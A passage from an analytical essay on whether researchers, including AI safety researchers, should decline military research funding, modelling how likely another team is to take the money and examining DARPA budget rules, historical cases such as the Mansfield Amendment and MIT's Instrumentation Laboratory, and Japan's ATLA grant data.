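An error of one unit in the estimate of $S$ changes $\Delta$ by one unit. The same error in $R$ changes $\Delta$ by less, because the formula multiplies $R$ by $p$. But a researcher may have no idea who the replacement team is, so the error in $R$ could easily be several times larger than the error in $S$.

The break-even value of $p$ for the harmful project is $(6 + S)/(2 - R)$. The table lists it for a few values, with everything else unchanged.

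| Value of $S$ | $R = -5$ | $R = -10$ | $R = -20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 4 | never | 0.83 | 0.45 |

With $S = 1$ and $R = -5$, the replacement team would do two and a half times as much harm as the researcher, but accepting still at best breaks even. With $R = -20$, accepting is worthwhile at odds of about one in three. Much of the disagreement about harmful projects could therefore come from different assumptions about how bad the other team would be.

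The answer for the useful project is less sensitive to the assumed values, but it can also change. If the replacement team is as good as the researcher ($R = 10$), refusing is better whenever $p$ is above about 0.63, because the researcher's other work is worth more than the other team's. If $R$ stays at 6 but $S$ rises from 1 to 4, refusing is better whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so a well-known researcher whose refusal would influence many people could be right to decline a project that an obscure researcher should accept.

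Estimating $p$ and $R$ separately and then multiplying their averages is also risky, because the two may be linked. Suppose the researcher in the harmful example doesn't know whether the field is crowded. If it is, replacement is likely ($p = 0.9$) but the next team is fairly careful ($R = -4$). If it isn't, replacement is unlikely ($p = 0.3$) but the only other team is very careless ($R = -16$). If each possibility is equally likely, the averages are $p = 0.6$ and $R = -10$, which give $\Delta = 0.2$, so the researcher should narrowly favor accepting. But when the two cases are calculated separately, $\Delta$ is $-1.6$ in each, so the researcher should refuse whether or not the field is crowded.

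Having many applicants doesn't guarantee a good runner-up. Todd argued that if ability is very unevenly spread, the top two candidates can differ a lot even when hundreds apply.

### Motivated estimates

The researcher who estimates these numbers usually wants the grant, which can pay for students, equipment and several months of the researcher's own salary. Small adjustments, none of them clearly dishonest, are enough to get the desired answer. In the harmful example with $p = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is $-1$. If the researcher raises $p$ to 0.55, lowers $R$ to $-11$ and adds another half unit for shaping the program, $\Delta$ becomes $+0.65$.

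Good evidence shows that people's judgments favor their own interests in some settings. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which negotiators' ideas of a fair deal favored their own side, and attributes this bias to negotiators evaluating information selectively. The bias made negotiations fail more often, and experimenters could reduce failures by helping people correct for it.

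Estimating $R$ is slightly different because it means judging how somebody else would behave. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) studied a similar judgment in *Conveniently Upset*. One player decided how many tokens to take from another, who could meanwhile accept a side payment that made all the tokens worth less. Players who were able to take more did so, and were also more likely to believe that the other player had accepted the side payment, even though there was a prize for guessing correctly. Similarly, a researcher who wants a grant has a reason to think badly of the team that would otherwise get it.

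Later experiments weakened this finding. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, repeated the game and again found that players who could take more had a lower opinion of their opponents. But they also asked neutral observers to guess, and checked the guesses against what opponents did. The players with the most to gain from cynicism were about right, while those with little to gain thought too well of their opponents. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with a larger sample than the original and didn't find the effect. If anything, the beliefs differed in the opposite direction.

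So these experiments give little reason to think that researchers will systematically judge the replacement team too harshly. But they are a limited guide, because the players were guessing at a simple choice that the experimenters could check, while a researcher who accepts a grant never finds out what the other team would have done. The estimates of $A$ and $D$ may be more biased than the estimate of $R$, because they depend on how good the researcher's ideas are and how much influence the researcher would have, and most people like to think highly of both.

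Researchers can also be biased toward refusing. Someone whose friends disapprove of military money may overestimate how much good refusing it would do, or the value of the work they would do instead.

One remedy is to ask people with nothing at stake to estimate the same quantities, as Ging-Jehli and colleagues did. A colleague in the same field who isn't applying could guess $p$ and $R$ without seeing the researcher's figures. The program manager knows more about $p$ than anyone, but probably wants the researcher to say yes. It also helps to work out the break-even value of $p$ before estimating it. A researcher who has written down that $p$ must be above 0.58 will find it harder to decide later that 0.4 is enough.

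Governments have a similar problem when they choose between projects. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different options, treats the comparison as impartial advice to the people who decide. A researcher working alone has to both make the comparison and decide.

### Reasons that don't fit the sum

Many people think that some reasons for refusing, such as promises, don't belong in a calculation like this. Suppose the head of a lab promised students that it would never take military money, and some of them joined because of that. Part of the harm from breaking the promise fits into $S$, since the students would trust the lab less and might tell others. If they have all graduated and would never find out, $S$ is about zero, but most people would say that the promise still counts for something. A promise is supposed to hold even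 when $\Delta$ is slightly above zero.

Integrity raises the same difficulty. George's objection to chemical weapons doesn't depend on what will happen if he takes the job, so it can't be resolved by estimating $p$. Some people act on reasons like this even when they believe that doing so will change nothing, as a minority did in Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment, and the formula would describe their decisions poorly.

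A partial answer is to give extra weight to harm that the researcher causes personally. MacAskill accepted that, on the usual view, causing harm is more wrong than bringing about an equal benefit is right. For instance, it seems wrong to bomb a factory to save 101 people if the bombing kills 100 civilians as a side effect. A researcher who agrees could multiply $A$ in the harmful example by three, from $-2$ to $-6$, which raises the break-even value of $p$ from 0.58 to 0.92. If $A$ is multiplied by four, accepting is never worthwhile, even when replacement is certain.

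Promises and deep commitments are harder to express as a multiplier, so a researcher could instead treat them as limits and use the formula only to choose among the options they allow. The limits needn't be absolute. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot one captive to save nineteen, so a large enough benefit might also justify breaking a promise about funding.

The harmful example may also depend on a broken promise. The researcher does only 2 units of harm where the other team would do 10. This might be because the researcher openly insisted on better testing and tighter limits and the agency agreed, or because the researcher quietly did less than the contract required, as Schindler did in his factories. In the second case, $A$ is $-2$ only because the researcher signed an agreement without intending to keep it.

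## What does a defense agency do with money that a researcher turns down?

Two terms in the formula for $\Delta$ depend on what the agency does after a refusal: $p$, the chance that it pays another team to do the same project, and $E$, the value of what happens to the money if it doesn't. US defense agencies usually spend their research money, but their rules let them spend it on something quite different. Premise 1, that the agency will spend the money anyway, is therefore much easier to defend than premise 2, that it will spend it on the same kind of project.

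### From Congress to a research team

Congress votes the Defense Department's money for research, development, test and evaluation each year. It came to $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). DARPA's share sits in a "defense-wide" account, which Congress divides into budget lines. A line is much broader than a research program. One DARPA line for basic research, Defense Research Sciences, pays for many programs.

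The fiscal 2026 money in the defense-wide research account is available for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). DARPA therefore has until September 30, 2027 to *obligate* it, which means to commit it legally, usually by signing an agreement with a research team. The team can still be paid after that date, but DARPA can't use any unobligated money to start something new.

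DARPA asks for proposals through *broad agency announcements*, public calls that describe a problem or research area and leave the approach to the applicants. Some calls serve a single program, so all applicants work on the same problem. Office-wide calls accept almost any idea that suits the office. One of these, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), appeared in June and would suit some AI safety researchers, since the office wants to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". Applicants first send an abstract, and only those DARPA invites can submit a full proposal.

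DARPA's *Proposer Instructions*, whose general terms apply to every DARPA call, allow the agency to open negotiations on "all, some, one, or none" of the proposals it gets. It can also fund only part of a proposal, or drop a team that doesn't agree to terms within a reasonable time. The clause doesn't require DARPA to replace a team that declines.

According to DARPA's guide to these announcements (2024), at least three government reviewers read each proposal if a program expects to make awards above $2 million. They decide whether it is "selectable", meaning that its strengths outweigh its weaknesses and it doesn't need extensive changes. Reviewers have to judge each proposal on its own, but the program manager can compare them. For each selectable proposal, the manager recommends funding all, part or none of the work.

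The selectable proposals that DARPA doesn't fund are its closest thing to a list of runners-up, though the form has no place to rank them. Some went unfunded only because the money ran out. Others were too risky, cost too much for what they offered, or duplicated an approach the manager had already chosen.

The director of the technical office usually makes the final decision. Under a binding instruction from DARPA (2024), the director can accept the manager's choices, ask for more work, choose different proposals, or withdraw the program's funding. The guide's sample timetable allows 28 days after proposals arrive for this decision. A successful team then receives an invitation to negotiate, which is not yet an award.

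### What can happen after a refusal

Suppose a university wins $3 million from DARPA for a project on controlling AI agents and turns it down. The money is less than 0.1% of DARPA's budget for 2026, and the program manager has several ways to use it.

The simplest option is to fund one of the selectable proposals that missed out. Reviewers have already approved it, so the manager mainly needs the director's agreement. If the call was for a single program, the new team will be working on the same problem, so premise 2 is roughly true. But the manager may not want a proposal they rejected for duplicating another team's approach, since it still duplicates that approach after the refusal.

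Under an office-wide call, the next proposal could be about something unrelated. The manager can't give the university's idea to another applicant, because DARPA forbids "technical transfusion", its term for sharing one applicant's technical solution with another. So when a researcher refuses an award for an original idea, DARPA loses the idea too, unless another applicant had the same one. The runner-up may also no longer qualify if it has since won an NSF grant for its project, because DARPA's current office-wide calls exclude work that another government agency has already agreed to fund.

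The program manager could also give more money to a team already in the program, for example by restoring work that DARPA had cut from a partly funded proposal or by paying for an optional extra phase. DARPA often announces the teams in a program, so the researcher could find out who the likely recipients are, and might well consider them careful. But those teams would probably do more of their own work instead of the project that the university refused.

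The manager could also propose a new topic. This is slower, because DARPA normally gives applicants at least 45 days to write a full proposal, and plans can change in the meantime. In May 2026, DARPA paused its *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide BAA* because of an internal reorganization, and it closed the call in June. Refused money could then no longer reach another AI project through that call.

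The money can leave the program as well. DARPA can move it to a different program in the same budget line without asking Congress. Moving it between lines is called *reprogramming*, and Congress limits how much the department can do without permission. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* sets the limit for a research line at $15 million or 20% of the line, whichever is less. For a line of $L$ million dollars, that is

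$$\min(15,\ 0.2L)$$

A $40 million budget line has a limit of $8 million, and any line of $75 million or more has a limit of $15 million. The limit covers the combined value of transfers into or out of the line, so several small transfers can use it up. The refused $3 million would fit easily within most lines' limits unless the department had already used up much of them.

These limits change slowly. The research threshold rose from $10 million in 2003 to $15 million by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that appropriators wanted to handle the department's requests faster but keep the thresholds unchanged. Congress also protects "special interest items", where it has added or cut money for a particular purpose. If it had added $20 million specifically for AI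 control research, any of that money a researcher refused would be much more likely to stay in the field.

Finally, the agency might not use the money in time.

Only some of these outcomes count toward $p$. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the program has a selectable runner-up, a 70% chance that the manager would fund it if it exists, and a 90% chance that it amounts to the same project. Then

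$$p = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$$

With these invented numbers, $p$ is about 0.5 even though the agency is certain to spend every dollar. In the earlier example of a harmful project, accepting was better only if $p$ was above 0.58, so the researcher should refuse. A researcher who took "they will spend it anyway" to mean $p = 1$ would accept.

The remaining probability goes into $E$, which is hard to estimate because a budget line can contain very different projects. Money that leaves an AI control program might pay for better mathematics or for better targeting. A researcher can at least read the descriptions of other programs in the same line in the department's public budget documents and judge whether the average one seems better or worse than nothing.

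### Money that is about to expire

Federal agencies have a reputation for spending whatever money they have left before the fiscal year ends on September 30. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested whether this happens with data on 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. They found that 8.7% of the money went out in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. They cite a Defense Department employee who described contractors camping outside contracting offices on September 30 in case some money came through.

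The two economists also looked at 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, for which the government had quality ratings that combined the views of agencies' chief information officers with data on cost and delays. Projects that began in the last week of the year had between 2.2 and 5.6 times higher odds of a lower score. The lower end was 2.3 in the version published four years later, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

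Their explanation is that agencies hold money back early in the year in case something important comes up. In the simplest version of their model, an agency with a budget $B$ spends $x_1$ in the first half of the year and $x_2$ in the second. It chooses the amounts to maximize

$$\alpha_1 v(x_1) + \mathbb{E}[\alpha_2 v(x_2)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 \le B$$

Here $v$ is the value of spending, which rises more slowly as the agency spends more. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how useful spending turns out to be in each half, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, needed because the agency doesn't learn $\alpha_2$ until the second half begins. Money left over at the end is worth nothing to the agency, so it always spends its whole budget. Liebman and Mahoney call the spending wasteful if the last dollar does less good than it costs society, or $\alpha_2 v'(x_2) < \lambda$,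 where $\lambda$ is that cost.

The model implies that the timing of a refusal matters. If a researcher declines an award a year before the money expires, the manager can wait for a good proposal or do something else with the money. With three weeks left, the manager has little to lose by funding something mediocre. A new call would take too long, so a proposal that reviewers have already approved becomes much more attractive. A late refusal is therefore more likely to send the money to a runner-up, and that runner-up is more likely to be one the manager had good reason to reject.

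This extrapolates from purchases of goods and services, and defense research differs in ways that probably make the rush weaker. DARPA has two years to commit its money instead of one. Its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) also offers an accelerated option for proposals of up to $2 million, with an award within 30 days of selection. A low score for an IT project means it was late, over budget or in trouble, which is different from a research team being careless about safety.

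Liebman and Mahoney found one exception to the rush, the Justice Department, which could carry unused IT money into the following year. Its IT spending showed neither a comparable surge nor a drop in quality. The evidence on quality fits their explanation, though they warned that it came from one agency and few contracts. In their full model, an agency allowed to keep unused money could do as much good with as little as 87% of its budget.

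Agencies don't always hurry to commit their money. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Show Trump Administration's Illegal, Targeted Withholding of Funds* found that by the end of July 2025, agencies had committed $26 billion less of their expiring money than usual, and argued that the delays were intentional. The worst cases were in health, foreign aid and small agencies that the administration wanted to close. In the defense-wide research account, OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* shows that about $5.1 billion from a special 2025 law passed into fiscal 2026 uncommitted but still available to the department.

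### Can slow spending shrink the budget?

An agency that leaves money unspent also risks getting less next time, because Congress may conclude that it didn't need so much. If enough teams refused grants, DARPA might fall behind on its spending and Congress might cut its budget, which could reduce military research.

There is some evidence that legislators think this way. Defense Daily reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to cut DARPA's fiscal 2014 request by $100 million, or 3.5%, partly because it doubted whether DARPA could spend all its money on time. The committee also cited general pressure on federal budgets and concerns about particular programs, so it isn't clear how much slow spending contributed. The cut was also only a committee's recommendation.

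Other proposed cuts are weaker evidence because the reports on them don't attribute them to slow spending. *Senate vs. Darpa* (2006) reports that Senate appropriators proposed cutting $400 million from DARPA's request in 2006, while the House granted the full request and added about $30 million. Inside Defense reported that Senate appropriators proposed in 2011 to take back $126.6 million that DARPA had already received.

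Pentagon budget officials cut $300 million, about 10%, from DARPA's budget for the following year and planned to cut another $200 million the year after, according to *Darpa Takes $300 Million Hit* (2007). They justified the cuts by saying that DARPA's new system of regular project reviews had linked money to results more effectively. An agency that stops funding disappointing projects may therefore appear to need less money.

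One refused award is far too small to have this effect. Even the proposed 3.5% cut was more than thirty times as large as a $3 million project. If most of the qualified teams in a field boycotted a program, they might slow it enough to attract attention, but legislators could then give the money to another part of the military.

### How the answer changes with the way of refusing

A researcher who *doesn't apply* might not have won anyway, so not applying has a smaller expected effect than declining an award. With a 20% chance of winning, the expected difference is about a fifth of $\Delta$, ignoring the time it takes to write a proposal. But if the program is very short of applicants, one missing proposal might help persuade the director that the program isn't worth running.

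*Declining an award* leaves the agency with any remaining selectable proposals and the money it had already assigned to the project. Here $p$ is likely to be highest in a crowded program with a fixed problem, especially near the deadline. It is likely to be lowest for an original idea sent to an office-wide call, because DARPA can't give the idea to someone else.

If a team doesn't renew its funding, the agency may not have the money for the next phase yet. DARPA often funds projects in phases, and the next one may depend on a later budget that Congress hasn't passed. The program manager can give more work to another team in the program, invite new proposals, or end that line of research. By then the first team's results are also available, so a replacement would have less to do from scratch.

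If a team *leaves midway*, the agency can recover only the money it hasn't already paid out or doesn't already owe. It can generally use this money for a new project only if the original two-year deadline hasn't passed. After that, the money sits in an expired account for five years, where it can cover adjustments to old commitments, and then goes back to the Treasury. Leaving late in a project is therefore the most likely way to take money out of military research, but it removes only a little and wastes work the agency has already paid for.

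DARPA has a rule for one small case of unused grant money. Under the Defense Sciences Office's call, a university can request up to $150,000 more a year to support a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who is a US citizen. If a student leaves and the university can't find an eligible replacement, DARPA reduces the scope of the work and takes back the remaining money. In this case, a shortage of suitable people stops the work even though the agency was willing to pay for it.

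### The Mansfield Amendment

Few historical cases show clearly what happens to money that an individual researcher turns down, but in some cases Congress, a university or the Defense Department ended military funding for existing research.

In 1969, Congress adopted an amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent connection to a specific military function. Mansfield thought that civilian agencies, above all the NSF, should fund general science. The following year, Congress softened the rule to allow research that the secretary of defense thought had a potential connection.

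The department reviewed its projects and concluded that only a small percentage failed the original test. That may be partly because it is easy to describe a project as militarily useful. A physicist studying how crystals form could mention radar components, and the same research would pass.

The clearest transfer involved a group of university materials science laboratories. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had set them up in the early 1960s, and the NSF, a civilian agency, took over about a dozen of them in 1972. Much of their research continued at the same universities. This was close to the ideal result for a researcher considering refusing defense money, because the new funder supported the same team.

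It is harder to say how much of the other research the NSF took over, because a chemist who lost Navy funding and won an NSF grant two years later might not appear as a transfer in either agency's records. Other researchers may have found money at their universities or changed subjects.

The military also kept most of its research budget, and some of that money shifted to work more closely tied to weapons. Historians of AI often cite the amendment as one reason ARPA turned from open-ended AI research to projects with definite military goals in the early 1970s. If they are right, removing general science from the defense budget helped make the remaining research more military. Refusing a basic research grant today could have the same effect, so an estimate of $E$ should allow for it.

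### MIT and its Instrumentation Laboratory

The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the guidance system that took Apollo astronauts to the Moon. It also designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles, which made it a target of student protests against the Vietnam War in 1969. Some protesters wanted MIT to convert the laboratory to civilian work. MIT considered shifting the balance of the laboratory's research but decided in 1970 to give it up. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit company in 1973, named the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory after its founder.

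The laboratory stayed in Cambridge, close to the university, and continued its missile work, developing guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles, which succeeded Poseidon. MIT no longer ran the research, but the Navy still had the same engineers and equipment. In the argument's terms, $p$ was close to 1, and the replacement team was the original team under a different owner.

This counts against the idea that an institution can stop a project by withdrawing from it. It doesn't support the claim that the work passes to less careful people, since the people hardly changed. But who could influence them may have changed. While MIT owned the laboratory, its faculty and students could argue about what it should build, and a university committee could recommend limits. After 1973 they had much less say. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, its other large defense laboratory, so it hadn't given up military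 research altogether.

The case is a poor guide to what happens when a professor declines a grant. The laboratory was a large organization with long-standing Navy contracts and rare skills, and it could leave the university intact. A professor's research group usually can't do that, so if the professor declines, the students and equipment stay at the university and the agency has to find another team.

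### Grants that the department canceled in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Defense Department ended many research grants itself. In March it said it was scrapping its social science research, including 91 studies on subjects such as migration and the effects of climate change, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. Later that month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the end of more than $580 million in programs, contracts and grants. About $360 million of that was grants. One of Hegseth's examples was a $9 million university award for "equitable" AI.

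The department cancelled the 91 studies because it wanted the research to stop, and it didn't look for other social scientists to do them more cheaply. The choice of team may therefore matter little once officials have turned against a topic.

Harvard's case was different, because the dispute was with the university. The department canceled its grants there in May 2025 as part of a wider government campaign against Harvard. One of them funded a DARPA project on biological threats. According to documents from Harvard's lawsuit, a DARPA official had asked to keep that grant, saying that Harvard was the best-performing team in the program and that losing the team would harm national security. The official evidently didn't think another team could easily replace it, even though DARPA had other teams working on the problem. In September a federal judge ruled that the government's cuts to Harvard's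 research funding were unlawful.

No public account appears to match the grants canceled in 2025 or 2026 to later awards, so nobody outside the department can say exactly where the money went. The department's research funding rose by $4.9 billion, or 3%, in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, while the NSF's fell by $310 million, also about 3%. A rescue like that of the materials laboratories in 1972 is therefore harder to repeat, because the main civilian alternative had less money to offer.

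A cancellation also differs from a refusal because the department no longer wants to fund the topic. When a researcher declines an award, the manager presumably still wants the project and has a reason to look for someone else. The 2025 cases show that defense money can leave a field quickly, but they would give too low an estimate of $p$ for a researcher who declines an award that the agency is keen to make.

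### The missing record of refusals

There seems to be no public record of declined defense awards. DARPA must publish information about the grants it makes, but it doesn't post the abstracts of grant proposals it rejects. If a researcher withdraws before signing, the public will usually see only the award another team received, or nothing.

DARPA has much of the information needed to predict who would receive refused money, because its staff must keep the proposals and evaluations of both successful and unsuccessful applicants. But in feedback sessions, staff are not allowed to reveal how many proposals they received or selected, or to discuss other teams' proposals. A researcher who asks the program manager "who gets this if I say no?" will therefore probably not get a full answer. It may be more useful to ask whether DARPA set the problem, whether it expects to fund several teams, and when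 the money expires.

A useful record of refusals would include the date and size of each offer, the stage at which the researcher refused, and the reason. The reason matters because teams also refuse over publication rules, intellectual property or overhead costs, and a manager may be able to change their minds by changing the terms. The record would also show which proposals rated selectable were still unfunded, which budget line and year the money came from, and what the agency did with it. Checking whether the money went to a less careful team would require both teams' plans for testing and safeguards, and a later assessment of how well each team followed them.

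It would also help to compare programs in which someone refused money with similar ones in which nobody did, because managers change their plans for many reasons and a runner-up might have received money anyway in the next year's budget. DARPA could publish most of this a few years later without naming the teams. Until an agency does so, estimates of $p$ will rest on agency rules, a few historical cases, and guesses about what a particular manager would do.

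## What happened in Japan when universities stayed away from defense grants?

Nobody outside DARPA can check where a refused award went, but Japan has had something close to an experiment. For several years most Japanese universities stayed away from a defense research program, and the agency running it published how many universities, public institutes and companies applied and how many won. The agency kept making awards, and other teams won them. Around 2023 the universities began to return, and by 2026 they were winning most of the awards.

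### The program and the objection to it

In 2015, Japan's Defense Ministry opened the program, whose Japanese name means "security technology research promotion program". Ministry official Asonuma (2015) explained the reasons in *A New Mechanism for the Defense Ministry to Bring In Dual-Use Technology*: civilian technology was advancing quickly, the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, and the ministry wanted access to research that could serve both. The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which the ministry set up that October, has run the program since then.

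ATLA sets the themes, researchers propose their own projects, and a committee of professors and other outside experts chooses among them. ATLA's *Security Technology Research Promotion Program* (2023) describes the work as "use-inspired basic research" concentrated in fields that civilian investors are unlikely to fund. Some of the themes would suit an AI safety researcher, including a 2023 theme on AI that stays robust in unfamiliar environments.

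Many Japanese scientists thought the program broke an old promise. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never take part in research for war, and it repeated this in 1967. In March 2017 it issued a third statement, about ATLA's program. The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun's *Universities and Military Research* (2026) recounts that the council reaffirmed the two earlier statements and expressed strong concern that the program had a clear military purpose.

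The council also objected that ATLA's own staff monitored ongoing research, which it considered heavy government interference. It wanted more civilian funding instead. It had no power to stop anyone from applying, but it urged universities to review such projects on technical and ethical grounds. Shinshu University went further and didn't let its researchers apply, and Hokkaido University withdrew from the program in 2018.

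### Who applied and who won

The table combines counts from ATLA's 2023 document and its *Explanatory Materials on the Fiscal 2026 Application Guidelines* (2026). The 2026 figures for applications and awards come from a Kyodo news agency report that Sputnik's *Applications for Japan's "Military Research" Funding Surge* (2026) relayed. "Companies" includes some nonprofit foundations, and the success rate is the share of all applications that won awards.

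| Year | Budget (billion yen) | All applications | From universities | All awards | To universities | To public institutes | To companies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 109 | 58 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8% |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 44 | 23 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 23% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 104 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 13% |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 73 | 12 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 27% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 101 | 9 | 21 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 21% |
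| 2020 | 9.5 | 120 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 18% |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 91 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 102 | 11 | 24 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 24% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 119 | 23 | 23 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 19% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 203 | 44 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 340 | 123 | 49 | 20 | 25 | 4 | 14% |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 560 | 291 | 47 | 30 | 11 | 6 | 8% |

In recent years, at least, the budget figures are the total value of the contracts ATLA could sign, including payments due in later years. In 2023 it could sign contracts for 11.2 billion yen but pay out only 9.6 billion. A year's budget also covers projects that began earlier, so dividing it by the number of new awards doesn't give the size of a typical award.

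### Other teams filled the places

From 2017 to 2022, ATLA made 123 awards. Companies won 62 of them, public institutes 47 and universities 14. The yearly total never fell, and it peaked in 2022, when only one university won. Premise 1, that the agency will spend the money anyway, held up well.

In an interview summarized by Japan Press (2019), the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi, a critic of military research, suggested that public institutes had stepped in so readily because critical public opinion affects institutes such as the Japanese space agency less than it affects universities. Ikeuchi also suspected that some of their researchers think scientists who live on government money should naturally do what the government asks. Japan Press is a Communist Party outlet and opposes the program, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the disapproval that kept professors away had little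 effect on the researchers who replaced them.

ATLA had some trouble finding projects to fund in 2019. Its spring call attracted 57 applications, but only six were for large projects, which can be worth up to 2 billion yen over five years. All six came from companies, according to the ministry's *Overview of Applications for Fiscal 2019*. ATLA made 16 awards, three of them large. On August 30, it announced in the ministry's *Fiscal 2019 Awards and Second Call for Proposals* (2019) that it would hold another call for large projects because of the number of awards.

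That call opened two weeks later. By November ATLA had 44 more applications, and it made five more awards, according to the ministry's *Applications and Awards in the Second Call of Fiscal 2019*. The University of Tsukuba was the only university to apply this time, and it won an award for research on impact-resistant carbon nanotube materials. So when ATLA couldn't fill all its places for large projects, it advertised again within the same year, and companies took most of the remaining places.

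Premise 2, that the money goes to the same kind of project, has weaker support. ATLA's 2026 call has 23 themes, from AI to hypersonic flight, and ATLA doesn't guarantee funding for any given theme. Applicants decide what to propose, so if an AI researcher stayed away, the grant could go to someone working on lasers. The large awards for 2024 listed in the ministry's *Guide to the Security Technology Research Promotion Program* include underwater radio for robots, a fast test for pathogens and a brain-like computer chip. With projects this varied, $p$ could be low even though ATLA was almost certain to spend the money.

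### How much did the universities hold back?

University applications fell from 58 in 2015 to 9 in 2019. Most of the drop came in 2016, before the Science Council issued its statement, so the statement can't explain all of it. Universities sent 60% fewer applications that year than in 2015, and companies and public institutes sent 59% fewer. The most likely reason is that only one in twelve applicants had won in the first round, and many decided it wasn't worth trying again.

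The 2017 figures are much better evidence that universities were holding back. The budget rose to 18 times its 2016 level, and ATLA introduced its large projects. Companies sent 5.5 times as many applications as the year before and public institutes about 2.5 times as many, while universities sent one fewer. If university applications had grown as fast as the institutes', there would have been about 56 instead of 22. University applications then fell to 12 in 2018, although the budget was still far larger than in 2016.

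Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the statement. The council had been debating military research since 2016, so some universities may have made up their minds before it published anything. Companies may also have been better suited to the large projects, since they have engineers and test equipment that a professor's laboratory lacks. But that can't be the whole explanation, because universities also sent few applications for small projects. In the spring call of 2019 they sent eight, compared with 28 from companies and 15 from public institutes. Ikeuchi said only that the council's objection might be behind the decline.

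Some university researchers may have taken part without appearing in these counts, because ATLA sorts each project by its lead researcher's institution. A professor could join a company's project as a partner, which would attract less attention on campus. In the spring 2019 round, the ministry also counted partners. Universities led two of the 16 winning projects and only one university was a partner in the others, so hidden participation was small in that round. It is harder to check in other years because the current rules let partner institutions ask ATLA not to publish their names.

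### Did their absence leave a weaker field?

The overall success rate rose from 8% in 2015 to 24% in 2022 because ATLA made 24 awards instead of 9. The total number of applications hardly changed, from 109 to 102, because companies and institutes sent 40 more while universities sent 47 fewer. So the higher success rate isn't a sign that the program ran short of applicants, which might have forced it to accept worse ones.

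The universities' absence still made a difference. If they had sent 58 applications in 2022, as they did in 2015, and the number of awards had stayed the same, the success rate would have been

$$\frac{24}{102 + 47} \approx 16\%$$

About half of the rise from 8% to 24% came from the larger number of awards, and the other half came from fewer universities applying. If every application had had the same chance, universities would have won about nine of the 24 awards instead of one. By this rough estimate, about eight other teams got their money because universities stayed away.

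The change in the success rate also depends on starting the comparison in 2015. The rate was already 23% in 2016, before the budget increase and the council's statement, and it was almost the same in 2022.

A higher success rate also doesn't show that the winners were worse, because ATLA's committee could still be selective. In the second call of 2019, it rejected 39 of 44 applications, including all 18 from public institutes. A better test is whether the missing university teams were stronger than the teams that took their places. From 2018 to 2022, 26% of university applications succeeded, compared with 22% of all others. In 2025 and 2026, after many universities had come back, the rates were 12% for universities and 9% for others. The committee seems to have slightly preferred university proposals. However, the few universities that applied when university applications were low may have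 been unusual. Ikeuchi described some of them as habitual applicants, and practice could have made their proposals better than average.

The finished projects did well by the committee's own standards. By 2023 it had assessed 58 of them, rating 33 better than expected, 20 as good as expected, 5 below expectations, and none in the lowest grade. These ratings are some evidence of scientific results, but not of how carefully anyone thought about the uses of the research. The committee may also have been generous to projects it picked itself, and some of the 58 were university projects from the early years.

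A single Japanese professor who decided not to apply in 2022 would have made almost no difference to the program, because ATLA turned down 78 applications that year and could have funded one of those instead. When dozens of professors stayed away together, they changed who did the research, and probably which research ATLA paid for, but they didn't reduce the number of projects.

### Did staying away improve the terms?

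By refusing grants, universities might also have gotten ATLA to offer better terms. The program's terms did change, and some of the changes addressed critics' objections. Knowing when each change happened helps in judging whether refusals caused it.

Freedom to publish was part of the program from the beginning, at least in some form. Globe magazine's *Japan Is Playing a Rather Big Game* (2026), a Chinese article hostile to the program, says the ministry used basic research and publishable results to bring universities in from 2015. In its 2021 review paper on the program, the ministry pledged never to restrict publication of the results or classify them as secret. Critics may have prompted this stronger wording, but universities didn't win the freedom itself by refusing grants.

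ATLA only partly addressed the council's complaint about interference by staff. In its 2023 rules, it promised that ministry staff would not interfere in the research or change a plan against the researcher's will, and would give instructions only to prevent misconduct or misuse of money. But ATLA still appoints its own researchers to monitor each project, although the council had objected to insiders doing this job at all. It called these monitors program officers in 2023 and advisers by 2026.

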